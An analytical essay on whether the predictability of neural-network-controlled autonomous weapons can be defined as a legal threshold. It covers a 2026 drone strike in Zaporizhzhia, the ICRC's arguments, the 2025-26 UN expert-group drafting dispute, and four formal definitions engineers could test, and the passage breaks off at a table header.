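# Can the predictability of a learned agent be specified well enough to serve as a legal threshold?

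## What would a legal threshold of predictability have to do?

A machine is predictable to the extent that people can know what it will do before they switch it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and some civil safety rules rest on similar ideas. But lawyers and engineers use "predictability" in several competing senses. This causes the most trouble when a neural network runs the machine, because nobody wrote down what the network will do.

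Suppose an operator is ordered to hit a fuel depot at the edge of a town with a small attack drone. The operator sets the place and the route, but a neural network will steer the last kilometre and select which object to strike, and the operator has no radio link to call the drone back. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the operator to attack only military targets and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The operator has to meet these duties before releasing the drone, so the lawfulness of the launch depends on what the operator can know at that point about which object the network will select.

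Drones much like this one already fly. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a strike on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two older men. Ukrainian investigators found a camera and a cheap Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage, but no antenna. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly toward, say, a gas station, and that the drone then uses its training to pick the final target, perhaps propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The account comes from one side of the war, though its physical details are specific. The minicomputer was unencrypted, so the investigators could see what kinds of target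 the drone's makers had trained it to recognise. But nobody could predict from a list of target types whether the drone would mistake a row of steel bins outside a café for propane tanks.

### Learned controllers and the closed loop

A learned controller is a neural network, trained rather than hand-written, that turns sensor readings into actions. In the Zaporizhzhia case, as far as the investigators describe it, the learned part recognised targets. On other drones the network also does the flying. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, covers designs that map raw sensor readings directly to flight commands, without the usual stages of perception, planning and control. Inspectors could read what passed between those stages, such as an object's label or a planned route, but a network that runs directly from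 sensor to motor need not contain any such readable information.

The controller in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) is small enough to describe in full. It takes in 17 numbers, processes them in two middle layers of 64 units each, and outputs four commands. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results and a constant. The units in the middle layers then pass the sum through a fixed curve. The controller has 18 × 64 + 65 × 64 + 65 × 4 = 5,572 weights and constants. The engineers wrote a reward, which is a score for good flying, and conditions for cutting a bad attempt short. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, then adjusted the weights and constants over 6 million time steps to raise the score. The engineers tested the trained controller in 100 trials of ten seconds each.

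Anyone can inspect all 5,572 numbers and calculate the exact commands that will follow any given reading. But an inspector will not find a rule such as "below twenty metres, climb" among them. Each response draws on thousands of weights at once, and the same weights also serve other responses, so no single weight has a meaning that an inspector could look up. Tabulating the answers is also impractical. With only ten possible values for each of the seventeen inputs, the table would have 10^17 rows. At seven microseconds a row, the speed that the review gives for one flight network, filling it in would take about 22,000 years, and the table would still omit every reading that falls between two rows.

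Smaller networks are also hard to predict. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a controller with just 2,084 adjustable numbers and flew it on ten real quadrotors (drones with four rotors) weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It adapts to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds because part of its internal state carries over from each step to the next. As a result, the same sensor reading can produce different commands depending on what came before. The controller was not trained to estimate the drone's thrust or weight, so any estimate it forms is unlabelled among its internal numbers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check learned controllers, notes that they generally do poorly in settings unlike their training and can be misled by inputs an adversary has crafted.

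A controller also acts repeatedly, in a closed loop with the physical system it steers. Each affects the other at every step, a cycle that ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) summarises as "sense-think-act". A command tilts the drone, the tilt changes what the camera sees, and the new picture produces the next command. Suppose the loop runs 100 times a second and a small error grows by one per cent at each step. The error is 2.7 times as large after one second and about 145 times as large after five. If it shrinks by one per cent at each step instead, less than a hundredth of it remains after five seconds. A fault too small to notice in any single command can therefore be harmless or disastrous, and examining the network alone will not show which.

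### Specification and operating domain

To call a drone predictable is to leave two things unsaid: what people can predict about it, and under what conditions.

A specification supplies the first. It is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, against which someone can check it. Engineers often write specifications in a formal notation, and Manganaris and colleagues describe one, signal temporal logic, that suits machines moving through continuous space. Let d be the drone's distance in metres from a hospital. The requirement that it stay at least 200 metres away for the first twenty minutes becomes

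□[0, 1200] (d ≥ 200),

where the box means "at every moment in the interval" and the interval is in seconds. The notation also yields a margin. A flight whose closest approach is 230 metres meets the requirement with 30 metres to spare, and one that comes within 180 metres breaks it by 20.

This works because distance is measurable. "Do not attack civilians" has the same grammatical form, but it doesn't refer to a measurable quantity. A sensor can't measure a person's legal status, which can depend on what the person is doing and why. An engineer can specify a stand-in, such as no strike within 50 metres of any human figure, and check whether the drone complies. Lawyers must judge whether the stand-in is close enough to the legal duty, since no calculation about the drone can settle that question.

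The conditions come from the operating domain, which is the place, weather, speed, targets and duration for which the makers intend the system. For the drone it might be a marked area of four square kilometres, in daylight, with wind below 12 metres per second, against vehicles only, for twenty minutes. The ICRC stresses that predictability depends on the environment, the system's interaction with it and the complexity of the task, as well as on the design, so a machine that behaves predictably in one place may not do so in another. When the ICRC wrote, the autonomous weapons in service were mostly air-defence and similar systems. They fired at objects such as incoming missiles, at sea or around military bases, for limited periods and usually under human supervision. Their behaviour was foreseeable largely because of where and how armed forces used them, and most of those conditions are absent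 for a drone over a city.

### What a threshold changes, and when it gets its content

A legal threshold is a condition whose presence or absence changes what the law permits, requires or presumes. A threshold of predictability could ban the drone outright, or restrict its use so that the operator may release it over open ground but not over a town. It could trigger a legal review, in which a state checks whether using a weapon would be lawful before it does so. Or it could shift the burden of proof, so that after a bad strike the law would presume fault unless the maker or the operator showed that the drone had met the threshold.

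How accurate the test must be depends on which of these purposes it serves. Suppose it wrongly flags one acceptable system in five. If flagged systems are only reviewed, the errors take up some weeks of experts' time. If flagged systems are banned, a fifth of the acceptable ones are lost, including any that would have harmed fewer civilians than the weapons armies would use instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the related argument that a first filter for regulating large AI models should use a quantity that is easy to measure early, even if better measures of risk exist.

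Legislators must also choose between a rule and a standard. A rule is a fixed line that anyone can check, such as a speed limit. A standard is a word such as "reasonable", which a court or official applies case by case. The legal economist Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. A rule against water pollution might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release. A standard would forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules take more work to write, that standards take more work to interpret and apply, and that people more often follow a law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. However, any fixed line will catch some harmless conduct and miss some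 harmful conduct.

By this account, "no unpredictable weapons" is a pure standard. But Kaplow observes that a vague law on hazardous substances already works almost like a rule if everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study. A treaty could likewise leave "unpredictable" undefined in its text and use an agreed engineering test to define it in advance. The drone's operator could then consult the test before launch instead of learning what the word meant from a tribunal years after the strike.

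### Four demands on a usable threshold

The threshold has to sort systems in advance, both because of the operator's position and because makers are tempted to approve their own products. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing its product's results can find reasons to approve it, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends fixing the criteria beforehand.

Different assessors must reach the same answer, because a ban that depends on which official assesses the system is hard to defend. A study of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk and excludes military ones, suggests that broad legal wording alone will not achieve this. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), legal experts read 120 technical files, three experts to a file, and scored how likely each system was to comply with one article of the Act, from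 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One file on credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s. The article on accuracy and robustness, the closest in the test to predictability, was among those with the widest average disagreement. The files were fictional, and some of the experts were still law students. Two experts with opposite leanings also caused a good part of the disagreement, and without them agreement rises to 0.786.

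Practitioners also struggle to classify AI systems under the Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of one large company as they sorted systems into the Act's risk classes. The employees had trouble with the legal definitions, but worked examples and plain explanations helped. The study contrasts the Act with the EU's regulation of medical devices, where detailed classification criteria rest on decades of practice. This is mildly encouraging for a predictability test, since it suggests that assessors can learn to agree if they have written criteria and cases to learn from.

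The threshold must track the harm that the law exists to prevent. A cap on a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) could be applied in advance, and every assessor would get the same count. But it would be close to useless, because the count is a poor guide to what the network does. Eschmann and colleagues compare their controller, which has 2,084 parameters, with an earlier one that has 114,872 and handles a simpler part of the flying. *Training Compute Thresholds* shows a similar trade-off among possible measures for large models, rating direct estimates of risk high for their link to risk but low for ease of measurement. Predictability alone is also not enough, since a drone that strikes every bus it sees is entirely predictable. The threshold needs a specification that forbids striking buses and a measure of how reliably the drone will keep to it.

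Finally, someone other than the maker must be able to check the result. Makers have reasons to report low risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators may have to produce their own estimates. Independent checking is harder with weapons, because the maker and the reviewing state are often on the same side and both want secrecy. The outside inspection in Zaporizhzhia took place only because drones had come down in enemy territory with their software unlocked.

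Engineers can offer three kinds of evidence toward meeting these demands. Reachability analysis uses a mathematical model of the closed loop to calculate a region certain to contain every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. If that region contains nothing the specification forbids, no flight within the model can violate the specification. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the system in use and intervenes when a stated condition is met, typically by handing over to a simpler fallback controller. It doesn't make the network any easier to understand, and its usefulness depends on whether it detects a problem while the fallback controller can still correct it. Scenario-based testing runs the system through described situations, in simulation or on a track, while testers vary conditions such as wind, light and the position of a vehicle.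 It can show that a failure exists, but as Manganaris and colleagues point out, a search that finds no failures does not guarantee that there are none.

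## Why did states disagree over the word "predictable" in the talks on autonomous weapons?

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has since argued that existing law already points to such a ban. In 2026 a United Nations expert group was still arguing over whether to include the word "predictable" in its text. Almost no delegates denied that a commander needs some idea of what a weapon will do. They disagreed about whether the law requires the weapon itself to be predictable or only requires the commander to predict its effects, and about how much prediction is enough.

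### From indiscriminate weapons to "blind firing"

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) starts its argument from customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Those rules prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as international humanitarian law requires. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A soldier who sprays a crowded market with rifle fire breaks that rule, but the rifle remains lawful because soldiers can normally aim it. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon satisfies the rule on weapons only if it can be used lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use.

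The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The user doesn't choose the specific person or object it strikes, and probably won't know which it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. But IHL places duties on people that can't be transferred to a machine, so the user has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC treats each of these strikes as an attack that begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make a decision.

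To make that judgement, the user must know how the weapon responds to what it senses. The weapon strikes when it detects a target profile, a general pattern of features such as shape, heat or speed. Its performance depends on whether the profile fits only military targets, whether the sensor detects the pattern correctly, whether the software reacts reliably and whether the munition hits what the software selected. If the design prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining the output, the user cannot check any of this. The ICRC concludes that using such a weapon would be "tantamount to blind firing". The user might hit an enemy by chance, but would not have directed the attack at one. A weapon whose user can never direct it at a military target is indiscriminate by nature.

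The ICRC applies this reasoning to "black-box" systems, whose workings are opaque to the weapon's reviewers, its users, or both. It worries even more about weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun, because they may start to apply force in ways the user did not foresee. The drones in Zaporizhzhia would pose a problem even without such learning, because a user who knows what types of target they attack does not thereby know what mistakes they are likely to make.

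The ICRC's argument is weakest on swarms, which are groups of machines that coordinate and may behave in ways that nobody designed into any single member. The ICRC says that people can know such behaviour only as probabilities that depend on the inputs they expect the swarm to meet. It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects from those probabilities, and concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

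Taken literally, a ban on weapons whose behaviour is known only as probabilities would cover ordinary artillery. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 200. The crew can't say where the next shell will fall, and they need these probabilities to say that a hospital two kilometres away is safe and a school 100 metres away is not. Engineers learn from testing how often a learned controller fails, which is also a probability, so the ban would cover far more than swarms.

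A better version of the argument is that an enemy can invalidate a swarm's measured probabilities. A shell's scatter depends on the gun, the charge and the weather, which the crew can measure and the enemy can do little to alter. A swarm's probabilities hold only for the inputs its testers anticipated, and an enemy has every reason to supply different ones, such as decoys that no tester tried. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. This is a good objection to probabilities whose conditions nobody can vouch for, but a commander could still rely on probabilities that testers measured under the conditions of the attack. The ICRC's paper does not draw that distinction.

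The ban that the ICRC recommends would cover weapons designed so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". No figure or procedure defines "sufficiently". The "and" is also ambiguous. Engineers might test a drone enough to predict its error rate but still be unable to explain any single error. The drone would be banned if failing any one of the three requirements is enough, but not if a weapon must fail all three. In its legal argument, the ICRC refers to a user who cannot "understand, predict or explain" the output, which favours the stricter reading. Under that reading, most weapons that use neural networks could be banned, however well their makers had tested them.

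### How the wording changed

States took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group.

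The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), a working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), does not contain the word "predictable". It forbids an attack with such a weapon if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in that situation. Unlike the ICRC's ban, this rule applies to a particular use, so the same drone could be allowed over an empty training range but forbidden over a town. It also differs by requiring whatever degree of foresight existing law demands. Elsewhere the draft calls on states to ensure that users can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, partly through limits on targets, duration and area. It also calls for testing and training to ensure that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do.

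The Chair's draft report listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in paragraph 39(c), among measures that states "should" take. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, dates the draft to 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these four terms. It argued that paragraph 39(c) and the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit would together put the older prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

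The Chair circulated further suggestions in August. He explained them on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session. He had removed "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous, and had made clear that the weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation. The passage was now paragraph 40(c), but it became 39(c) again on 3 September, when he deleted an earlier paragraph.

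| Version | Paragraph | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Sections III and IV | Effects that users can anticipate and limit; no use of "predictable" |
| 7 July 2026 | 39(c) | Targeting functions adequately predictable and reliable; traceability and explainability |
| August 2026 | 40(c) | Targeting functions predictable and reliable; functioning and effects predictable, explainable and traceable |
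| 3 September 2026 | 39(c) | Targeting functions adequately reliable; "predictable" and "traceable" kept without a qualifier; "explainable" gone |

The Chair removed the vague word "adequately" from "adequately predictable", which made the sentence harder to accept for delegations that could accept the earlier wording. A strict reader could take "predictable" alone to mean predictable without exception.

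### Do the words mean anything definite?

Russia's delegate told the meeting on 2 September that the meaning and application of the concepts were still unclear. Russia was willing to help define them but objected to a text that mentioned them without defining them. The United Arab Emirates also saw no agreed technical or legal definition, and did not want states to treat the words as absolute or uniform technical requirements. Its delegate cared about whether the people in charge understood the system well enough to make informed decisions. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because it could not tell what they would require of a weapon's designers. China wanted to delete every term except "reliable". According to the United Nations transcript, its reason was that states differ in their military circumstances and that international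 rules should not reach too far into their domestic affairs.

The British delegate made the complaint most precisely that afternoon, observing in the United Nations transcript that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning. A lawyer might misread "traceable" as meaning that a weapon's action can be traced back to a responsible person, when engineers usually mean that the data and steps that led to an output can be reconstructed. The United Kingdom still proposed changing "predictable" to "sufficiently predictable" rather than dropping it.

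The lack of a definition for "predictable" is a reason to write one and doesn't show that the term is meaningless. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians, though no treaty gives a number for "excessive". But soldiers and lawyers have had decades of practice applying that word, and almost none applying "predictable" as a legal term.

On 3 September, Nottingham University's representative proposed that predictability should mean reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. According to the United Nations transcript, none of the delegations that discussed the paragraph later that afternoon took up the definition. It would have improved the text, because it specifies what people must predict and limits the duty to foreseeable conditions. But it doesn't specify how often predictions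 must be right to count as reliable, which is the hardest part, since a 90% success rate is enough for some purposes and far too low for others.

### How much prediction is enough?

Turkey's delegate objected most directly to the removal of "adequately", saying that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. A literal reader could take the new sentence to require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one that a human operates. France also wanted the qualifier back, and pointed out that full explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Israel proposed "sufficiently predictable and reliable" and wanted to delete everything after it, because its delegate feared that requiring predictable effects might suggest more certainty than IHL demands.

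Australia, Singapore and Japan joined them in the afternoon. Australia's delegate told the United Nations meeting that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within IHL. This is more useful than the adverb alone because it gives a purpose to measure the qualifier against, so an assessor knows to ask what the commander has to decide.

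Supporters of the paragraph did not want to require certainty, so the two sides were close on a point that took up much of their time. Norway's delegate thought the qualifier was unnecessary because nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider adding it. Pakistan, which defended the four words more fully than any other state, said on 3 September that it did not seek absolute predictability and was open to any qualifier.

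But even if states had agreed on "adequately", they would not have known which weapons pass. If the drone sent to the fuel depot picked the right object in 98 of 100 test flights, one reviewer might call it adequately predictable because it did better than the human crews she has worked with. Another might refuse to approve it because it attacked buses in the other two flights. The word doesn't settle which reviewer is right, which makes it a standard in Kaplow's sense.

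### Does the law already require it?

Some delegations doubted that predictability belonged in the text even with a qualifier. The American delegate argued on 2 September that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. The United States was prepared to use some of the language if the text explained how each measure served the existing rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets, avoiding excessive harm and taking precautions. Its own proposal called for testing to assess reliability and left out "predictable". The United Nations transcript also shows that the United States was far from the ICRC's position on banning weapons outright. The American sentence on legal reviews distinguishes weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances from those that are lawful in some. Under the ICRC's test, a weapon would be banned if there were even one normal or expected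 circumstance in which it could not be used lawfully.

Pakistan's delegate had already made the opposite case earlier that morning, giving each word its own work to do:

- Predictability lets a person judge beforehand, from the anticipated effects, whether an attack will be lawful.
- Reliability means that the system goes on behaving as that person expected, without which the judgement would be worthless.
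- Traceability and explainability matter after the attack, when investigators must establish what happened and who is accountable.

On this view, deleting the words would cut the link between the paragraphs on human judgement and those on accountability. The ICRC's delegate agreed and called them bridging concepts. Brazil derived predictability and reliability from the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Utrecht University's representative conceded that IHL treaties do not list predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that several of their rules presuppose it. Nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians without some ability to foresee it. The representative suggested spreading the substance of the four words across the text, so that it would survive even if the group failed to agree on paragraph 40(c). According to the United Nations transcript, the representative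 thought the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate already amounted to a requirement of predictability.

Israel's delegate seems to have read that ban in much the same way, and so wanted "anticipated" removed too. The delegate argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from information reasonably available before the attack. It does not separately require that a weapon's effects be capable of being anticipated, the delegate said, and surprises are common in battle. Replacing "predictable" with a milder synonym would therefore not have ended the dispute.

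A simple case shows how the ICRC's position differs from Israel's. One operator has test results showing that the drone picks the wrong object in one flight out of fifty over streets like those around the depot. She can weigh that risk against the value of the target. A second operator has the same drone but no test results, so even if he makes every reasonable effort with the information available to him, he has almost no basis for judging the risk. Under the ICRC's position, he must not launch because he cannot tell what the drone is likely to hit. A duty of reasonable effort, as Israel described it, does not by itself settle whether he may launch. It governs how he uses the information he has, but it is less clear that it obliges anyone to produce that information.

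Pakistan and Utrecht University made the stronger argument in this exchange. A duty to weigh expected harm makes little sense if the person under that duty has no basis for any expectation. Switzerland's delegate made the same point the next day, asking how a state could comply with the law, for instance by estimating civilian harm, if it could not predict its weapon's effects. But this argument shows only that the user needs some foresight. It can't show that the law requires 98 correct flights in 100, or 99.9, and it applies more clearly to the effects of an attack than to the inner workings of a network.

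Ireland's delegate called IHL a floor and not a ceiling, an argument that didn't depend on finding predictability in existing law. The delegate also noted that the treaty's amended protocol on mines already contains engineering requirements that the general law does not. Norway added that paragraph 40 only recommended measures and so could hardly impose new obligations. The Philippine delegate described the group as split between states that regard IHL as sufficient and states that want further safeguards because these weapons are so complex. A state that thinks IHL is sufficient has reason to object even to a well-defined word if it adds to existing law.

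### What the group adopted

The Chair's revised draft of 3 September satisfied few of those who had complained. He restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". He moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence without a qualifier, and Turkey's delegate asked for one there too. He also removed "explainable", which Pakistan, Austria, Chile and Peru regretted. The United States said it preferred to delete all of paragraph 39(c), though it was still willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion, while Ireland, Panama, Switzerland, Belgium and others wanted to keep the paragraph. With six speakers still waiting, the Chair asked whether any of them had a solution and then set the paragraph aside, according to the United Nations transcript.

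The Chair had also changed the opening of paragraph 39. Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on the morning of 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new draft states were to ensure that people can understand these things. With this small change, a state could meet the wording with a weapon that its engineers can understand but the drone operator launching it does not, although the draft separately recommended training.

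The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after a last formal meeting at which the Chair stopped the clock and sent delegates to another room to finish the text. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Turkey's delegate accepted the elements on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, and that even sentences with "must" bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

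The following week, In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference. In the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. He does not mention predictability, but his summary is too brief to show whether the word remained in the report. Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia welcomed the report and repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the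 group's progress but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

The adopted definition of an autonomous weapon also makes predictability harder to test. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that a network of sensors, computers and weapons may divide its tasks differently from one attack to the next. For example, one drone may find the target today and another tomorrow, with a different computer confirming it. The combination that will make up the weapon system may not be known in advance, so testers would have to decide what to test before they could assess whether it was predictable.

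Austria wanted the Review Conference to adopt a mandate to negotiate a protocol, while Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. On 21 November 2026 the conference decided to "elaborate" an instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. States that resisted "predictable" in September may find the word easier to accept if the instrument does not bind them.

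## What can "unpredictable" mean, and which meanings can be measured?

To define "unpredictable", lawmakers have to specify who is predicting, what they are predicting and how often they must be right. The delegates in Geneva spent most of their time on the last of these, but engineers can't measure predictability until lawmakers have settled all three. The same machine can count as predictable or unpredictable depending on what they choose.

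In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel tried to clarify the vocabulary. According to *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the report, it was still unclear what "predictable" meant for an intelligent system and how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold.

### What the word runs together

Holland Michel separates technical from operational predictability. A drone is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. Suppose an operator sends a drone to search a bombed building. It may fly as well as it did in testing, but she can't predict which turns it will take because she doesn't know which corridors have collapsed.

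The ICRC makes a related distinction between knowing how a weapon works and knowing the outcome of using it. One of its examples is a loitering weapon that waits over an area until it detects a radar, then flies at the radar and explodes. The user may know exactly which signal triggers the weapon, and may trust it to respond every time, without knowing which radar it will hit, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. The rules on civilian harm concern the outcome, so a user who understands how the weapon works can still be unable to apply them.

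The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns what the system will do in particular circumstances. The drone that picked the right object in 98 of 100 test flights and attacked buses in the other two is 98% reliable, whatever caused the failures. If a bus was in view on only those two flights, an operator can prevent the failures by keeping the drone away from buses. She has no such remedy if a bus was in view on fifty flights and the drone attacked it on two of them for no reason anyone could find.

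A machine can also surprise people without malfunctioning. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, treat predictability as the degree to which people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They argue that even a system with no detectable design errors may produce formally correct but unwanted outcomes that nobody could have foreseen at deployment.

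Foresight also varies from person to person. The drone's maker has the test record and the network's weights, while the operator knows the town. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) concludes that predictability is not a static or universally measurable quality, partly because it depends on how well the people involved can understand the system. This is a good reason not to give a drone a single predictability score, but a test can still measure predictability for specified people in a specified place. The test would have to score their forecasts, not their confidence. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how far users feel able to predict a system, and a persuasive training course could raise that feeling without making anyone's forecasts more accurate.

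Some unpredictability comes from chance and some from ignorance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible forecaster can only give heads a 70% chance before each toss, however much they study the coin. The flight controllers described earlier are deterministic, meaning they produce the same command given the same reading and internal state. Their failures look random mostly because of ignorance about what the sensors will encounter and how the network will respond, and testers can reduce that ignorance.

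UNIDIR describes the failures of autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Both can be true because a maker may know that about two flights in a hundred will go wrong without knowing which two. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold people legally responsible for a failure they could not specifically have anticipated, yet the fact that all such systems fail may itself be grounds for anticipating harm.

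All of this assumes that the machine stays the same. If a weapon keeps learning in use, its weights change after testing, and the test results describe an earlier version of it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider it almost certain that such systems cannot go through the testing and verification that armed forces need before fielding a weapon. The small quadrotor controller of Eschmann and colleagues is an easier case because its weights stay fixed and only its short-term memory changes, so testers can treat that memory as part of the starting state. But performance can change even when the weights don't. Colijn and Podar (2025), in the advocacy paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, after which an unaltered network may recognise its soldiers less well.

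### Four definitions that engineers could test

The strictest of the four builds on reachability analysis. Under this reachability definition, a machine is predictable if its reachable set, meaning every state it can get into, never meets a set of forbidden states:

R(X₀, W, T) ∩ F = ∅

Here X₀ is the set of permitted starting states, W is the range of disturbances such as gusts, T is the duration and F is the forbidden set. The formula means that the reachable set and the forbidden set do not overlap. For the drone, it might mean that it cannot come within 200 metres of the hospital within twenty minutes of launch, from any launch point in the marked area and in any wind below 12 metres per second.

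The definition ignores how rare a disturbance is, so a sequence of gusts that would occur once in a billion flights counts as much as a daily breeze, provided W includes it. Engineers can seldom compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and may be larger. The machine passes if the over-approximation avoids F. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may be unable to reach the overlapping part.

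A violation-rate definition is more forgiving, since it tolerates violations if they are rare enough:

Pr(violation in s) ≤ ε for a situation s drawn from D, with confidence 1 − δ

D is a distribution that describes which situations the machine will meet and how often. ε is the highest violation rate the law allows, and δ limits the chance that a machine above that rate passes the test by luck. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, a machine whose true violation rate is above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

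Whether the drone passes depends heavily on D. Suppose it strikes the wrong object on 0.1% of flights over open road and on 10% of flights over streets with buses. If 95% of the flights in D are over open road, the overall rate is about 0.6% and the drone passes. If only half are, the rate is about 5% and the same drone fails. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

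Neither of these definitions involves anyone making a prediction. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the forecaster instead. They take a family of forecasters, 𝓕, with a limited budget b of data, computing power or time, and define unpredictability as the lowest average error that any of them can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], over all forecasters p̂ in 𝓕 with budget b

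S is a scoring rule that compares the forecast p̂ with the result v. *PredictaBoard* (2025) applies the same definition to language models. A legal version would name an actual observer and set a maximum error β. With a common scoring rule, the Brier score, this forecasting definition becomes

E[(q − y)²] ≤ β

where q is the probability that the observer gives to an outcome beforehand, and y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who correctly says 70% for the biased coin scores 0.21 on average, and nobody can do better.

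Zhou and colleagues show that the Brier score improves when forecasts use information about the situation. Their data came from a competition in which AI agents navigated a simulated arena to reach rewards. Forecasts based only on each agent's average success scored 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position improved the score to 0.154, and using every available feature improved it to 0.148. Those three features therefore helped nearly as much as the full set, though the improvement over using each agent's average was modest.

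The last of the four is a stability definition. It requires small changes in input to cause only bounded changes in output:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

The double bars denote distance, f turns an input into an output, and L is the most that f may magnify a difference between inputs. If L is 2, a sensor error of 0.1 can change the command by at most 0.2. The radius r limits the requirement to inputs that are close together.

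Engineers can apply this requirement to a single command or to the whole closed loop after it has run for some time. The results can differ enormously, because an error that grows only slightly at each step can become very large within seconds. The requirement can't hold everywhere for a machine that makes yes-or-no choices. Any weapon that sometimes fires and sometimes holds fire has to switch somewhere, so some pair of nearly identical readings will produce opposite results.

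### Five hard cases

The table shows how five awkward cases fare. "Yes" means that the case meets the definition and so counts as predictable.

| Case | Reachability | Violation rate | Forecasting | Stability |
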